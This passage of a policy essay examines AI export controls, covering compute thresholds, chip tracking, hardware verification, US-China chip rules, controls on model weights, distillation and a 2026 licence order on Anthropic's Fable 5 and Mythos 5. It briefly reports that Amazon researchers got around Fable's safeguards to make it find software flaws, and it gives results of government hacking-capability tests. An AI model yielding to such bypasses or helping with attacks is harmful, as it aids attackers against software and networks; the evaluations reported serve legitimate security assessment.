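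A fixed technical limit becomes outdated, which is a serious weakness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the computation used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the best systems in three years would use 64 times as much computation as a limit set to match today's best. Officials would have to keep raising the limit, as they did for computers in the 1990s, or let it cover more and more ordinary products. Better training methods cause the opposite problem by letting developers reach a dangerous capability while staying under the limit.

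Checking how chips are used is also harder than checking how nuclear fuel is used. A big data centre is easy to find from the electricity it uses, but Ansari points out that this doesn't show whether it is training AI or doing other work, such as climate modelling. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy where the data centre cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Even if the software identified training perfectly, it would not show what the resulting system was for.

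### Treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that governments treat AI chips much as they treated uranium. They argue that controlling uranium let states enforce rules and limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that chips now have similar strategic importance. Governments would track shipments, count inventories and use location features in the chips to find smuggled ones.

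"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes chip controls with a narrower aim than the current American rules. They would keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Under its strategy, the great powers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give one country dominance. China could in principle share the aim of keeping chips from terrorists, as the Soviet Union shared the aim of keeping nuclear weapons scarce.

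The comparison with uranium works best for training the largest systems, which takes many thousands of chips, and less well for running them. A country with a tenth of the uranium needed for a bomb cannot build one, but a copy of a finished model can run on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. Chips are also reusable, so they can do harmless work during an inspection and harmful work afterwards.

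Belfield's proposal borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of the largest training projects. Nuclear suppliers similarly require full-scope safeguards. Chip suppliers would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry. They would then record each change of owner, carry out random audits and eventually build checks into the chips.

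Belfield says the plan depends on AI progress continuing to require huge amounts of computing power. It also depends on buyers believing that certification is a technical judgement. They would be hard to convince while the United States uses chip licences in trade bargaining, as it did over rare-earth magnets in 2025. China is the hardest case, because it would have to accept inspections from a system built on controls meant to hold it back.

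The checks are not ready. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. One of these is a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's calculations. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip to verify what the chip had done, and randomly testing one device in every thousand for tampering. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63 percent. But if the attacker needed only one altered device, the chance would be 0.1 percent. Aarne and Petrie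 say that training a forbidden model would take many altered devices, while stealing a finished model might take only one. Random chip inspections would therefore be much better for enforcing a treaty on training than for preventing theft.

### Whether the yard stays small

Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan described American policy towards China as a "small yard" of restricted technologies with a high fence around it. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno predict that the yard will grow for the same reasons that American controls grew during the Cold War. Chinese policy combines civilian and military technology, which gives American officials a reason to treat almost any Chinese company as a military supplier. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington restricted exports to six Chinese aerospace companies. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno,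 "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard."

Lind and Mastanduno's prediction fits the Biden years better than what followed. They wrote in 2025 that the range of restricted technologies would probably grow further under Trump, but his administration has since allowed sales of stronger chips. According to S&P Global (2026), by July 2026 the Commerce Department had added no company to its main list of restricted buyers since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008. Congress is now trying to widen the controls while the president trades some of them away. The Cold War record suggests we should expect both, since presidents then also used controls for bargaining.

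The two scholars also expect allied cooperation to weaken, because conditions for it are worse than they were under CoCom. The Soviet Union threatened most members directly and traded little with them. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the Netherlands faces no direct Chinese threat. CoCom's decisions also applied to all its members at once, whereas the United States now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese companies used the delay between American and allied rules to stockpile chipmaking machines.

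So far the allies have complained about the controls but mostly complied with them. Another former official said that the Netherlands had agreed to limits only "under significant duress". The United States also made concessions, such as letting Samsung, SK Hynix and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC keep supplying their own factories in China. Lind and Mastanduno oppose creating a new CoCom, because it would force governments to choose sides openly and some might refuse.

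James Lewis of CEPA doubts that the United States can deny anyone a technology that has already spread around the world. He argues that Chinese engineers can combine weaker chips or use older ones for military work, and that restrictions encourage China to build its own industry. But he names the designs for parts of military jet engines as an exception, because controls protected the knowledge needed to make those parts.

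Defenders of the chip rules can argue that advanced chipmaking is more like jet engines than like the encryption software of the 1990s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the policy analyst Emily Kilcrease as saying that virtually every chip depends on some American tools or design software. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could not buy ASML's best machines. It used older ones to make advanced chips, but a larger share of its chips were faulty than of TSMC's.

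This makes Lewis's objection weaker for chipmaking equipment than for finished chips, which are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox. Because there are few suppliers, they can refuse to sell, but the lost sales also fall on those few companies. ASML has far more to lose in China than a maker of centrifuge parts had in Libya. China has also hired former ASML employees and spent heavily on replacing foreign machines, so the advantage may not last.

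### What the rules have done to Chinese AI

The evidence suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without preventing Chinese companies from building strong models. Nvidia designed the H800, a slower version of its H100 chip, for China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites an expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need at least 3,000 H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Running more chips also takes more electricity, which Chinese developers have been willing to pay for.

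In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that experts compared with the best American ones even though DeepSeek had used fewer and less advanced chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes this result to better memory management and training on artificial data. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint.

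Lind and Mastanduno suggest that a shortage of chips may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Engineers with too few chips have a strong reason to write efficient software, but a company with plenty of chips can adopt the same methods, so the shortage is not obviously an advantage. The early Chinese successes are also an imperfect test of the controls, because companies had stockpiled H800s while Nvidia could still sell them without a licence.

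In July 2026, British and American government testers made a more direct comparison when they examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in browser software turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
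| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models, though it was the best open-weight model yet on the browser test. Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download and run. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. The results also don't show how much of the gap is due to chip controls, since money, data and talent matter too.

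Whether controls succeed depends on their aim. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, they succeed as long as the gap lasts, even if Chinese models improve. Controls meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, however, may fail if anyone can download a slightly weaker model.

### The control on model weights

A working AI model consists of its design and its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Biden's framework of January 2025 put the weights of some models on the American control list for the first time. It covered closed models, which the developer keeps private, if they took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train.

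An H100 can do about 990 trillion calculations a second, but large training projects use only part of that capacity. At 40 percent of capacity, about 29,000 H100s would take 100 days to reach the limit. The limit is roughly five times the computation Belfield gives for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.

The rule left out open-weight models, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a secure data centre in a restricted country, but not to publish them worldwide. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody learned how well its control on weights would have worked.

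### The Mythos and Fable letter

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners to help them find and fix software weaknesses.

Three days later Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the text, which applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not ban American customers from using the models, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had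 to switch them off for everyone to comply. It later explained that it could not check users' nationalities in real time.

The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick feared such users could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that a regulation about particular countries could justify a restriction on nearly every foreigner, and notes that the letter did not identify the military uses.

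The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the claim is true, the order restricted a capability that foreigners could already get elsewhere. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

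The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of approved organisations, but kept the restriction on Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June a second letter ended the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos remained limited to certain American organisations. By then Anthropic had added a filter to block the technique in the Amazon report and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

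The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the use of export controls on models and access to them unprecedented. It is also legally doubtful, because customers receive answers but never the weights, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules do not cover. The government could reply that customers can use the answers to build a copy of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though an engineer could work out some of its source code.

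On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter asking what standard he had applied and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a hearing in July, Kessler said that the order had not needed formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily before releasing new models.

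The nuclear law of 1978 gave exporters published conditions and the promise of a licence. The letter to Anthropic offered neither, and it gave allies no special treatment. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. They compare the episode with American control of GPS, which led Europe to build its own satellite navigation system. A government that expects sudden refusals has a reason to find another supplier, even if it agrees about the danger.

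### Copying and distillation

Stealing a model's weights, unlike stealing a centrifuge, leaves the original in place. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If compressed to half a byte each, which is common, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Further copies cost almost nothing. Officials seized the Khan network's centrifuge parts from a ship, but they cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

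Distillation lets a developer imitate a strong model without stealing its weights. The developer sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model may be weaker than the original, but the developer skips much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. The original model's owner can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but a determined developer can spread them over many accounts. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities in this way.

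Controls on physical goods still have some effect, because training a model by distillation takes chips, and so does running a stolen one. A model is also easier to withdraw than most weapons technology, provided it stays on the developer's servers and its weights are not public. Anthropic cut off its customers within hours, but no government could switch off the machine tools that Toshiba had sold to the Soviet Union.

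### A rule aimed only at terrorists

Suppose the United States had a rule meant only to keep terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. The rule would name no rival country. Government scientists would test each leading model before release. If a model could give substantial help with such an attack, the developer would have to guard its weights, block dangerous requests and check the identity of anyone who needed an unfiltered version.

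| Case | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| A Brazilian bank uses the filtered model to write software | No licence needed |
| A German security firm wants the unfiltered version to test a power company's network | Licence after an identity check |
| An anonymous customer asks how to make a virus more dangerous | The developer blocks the request |
| A developer wants to publish the weights of a model that failed the test | Refusal |
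| A terrorist group runs a model that someone has already published | The rule has no effect |

The rule would hardly affect chip exports. Hendrycks and his co-authors would add chip tracking, but sales could continue to any buyer not linked to a terrorist group or pariah state. Most of the burden would fall on legitimate users and on developers who want to publish their models.

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day, 100 of them from terrorists. A filter that blocks 99 percent of the dangerous requests and only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, or about a thousand harmless requests for each dangerous one. Many of those harmless requests would probably come from biologists and security researchers. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff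 when it brought Fable back. It said its new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests, which it passed to a weaker model.

Published models are the largest gap. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Running such a model takes few chips, and Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious groups could probably still get small amounts of computing power even under an elaborate system of chip controls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding from March 2026 that one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost only about £65, although no public model completed it. Biological weapons are harder to make because a terrorist would also need materials and laboratory skills, so the existing controls on pathogens and equipment would still matter.

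American law could not close the gap while Chinese companies were free to publish comparable models. China has some reason to cooperate, since terrorists could use those models against Chinese targets too, and it voted for Resolution 1540 in 2004. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China might restrict future models if someone used Chinese ones against its interests. But the United States would be asking China to help keep AI from terrorists while trying to keep advanced chips from China. Without Chinese help, the rule would delay terrorists only until someone published a model as capable as the ones it protected.
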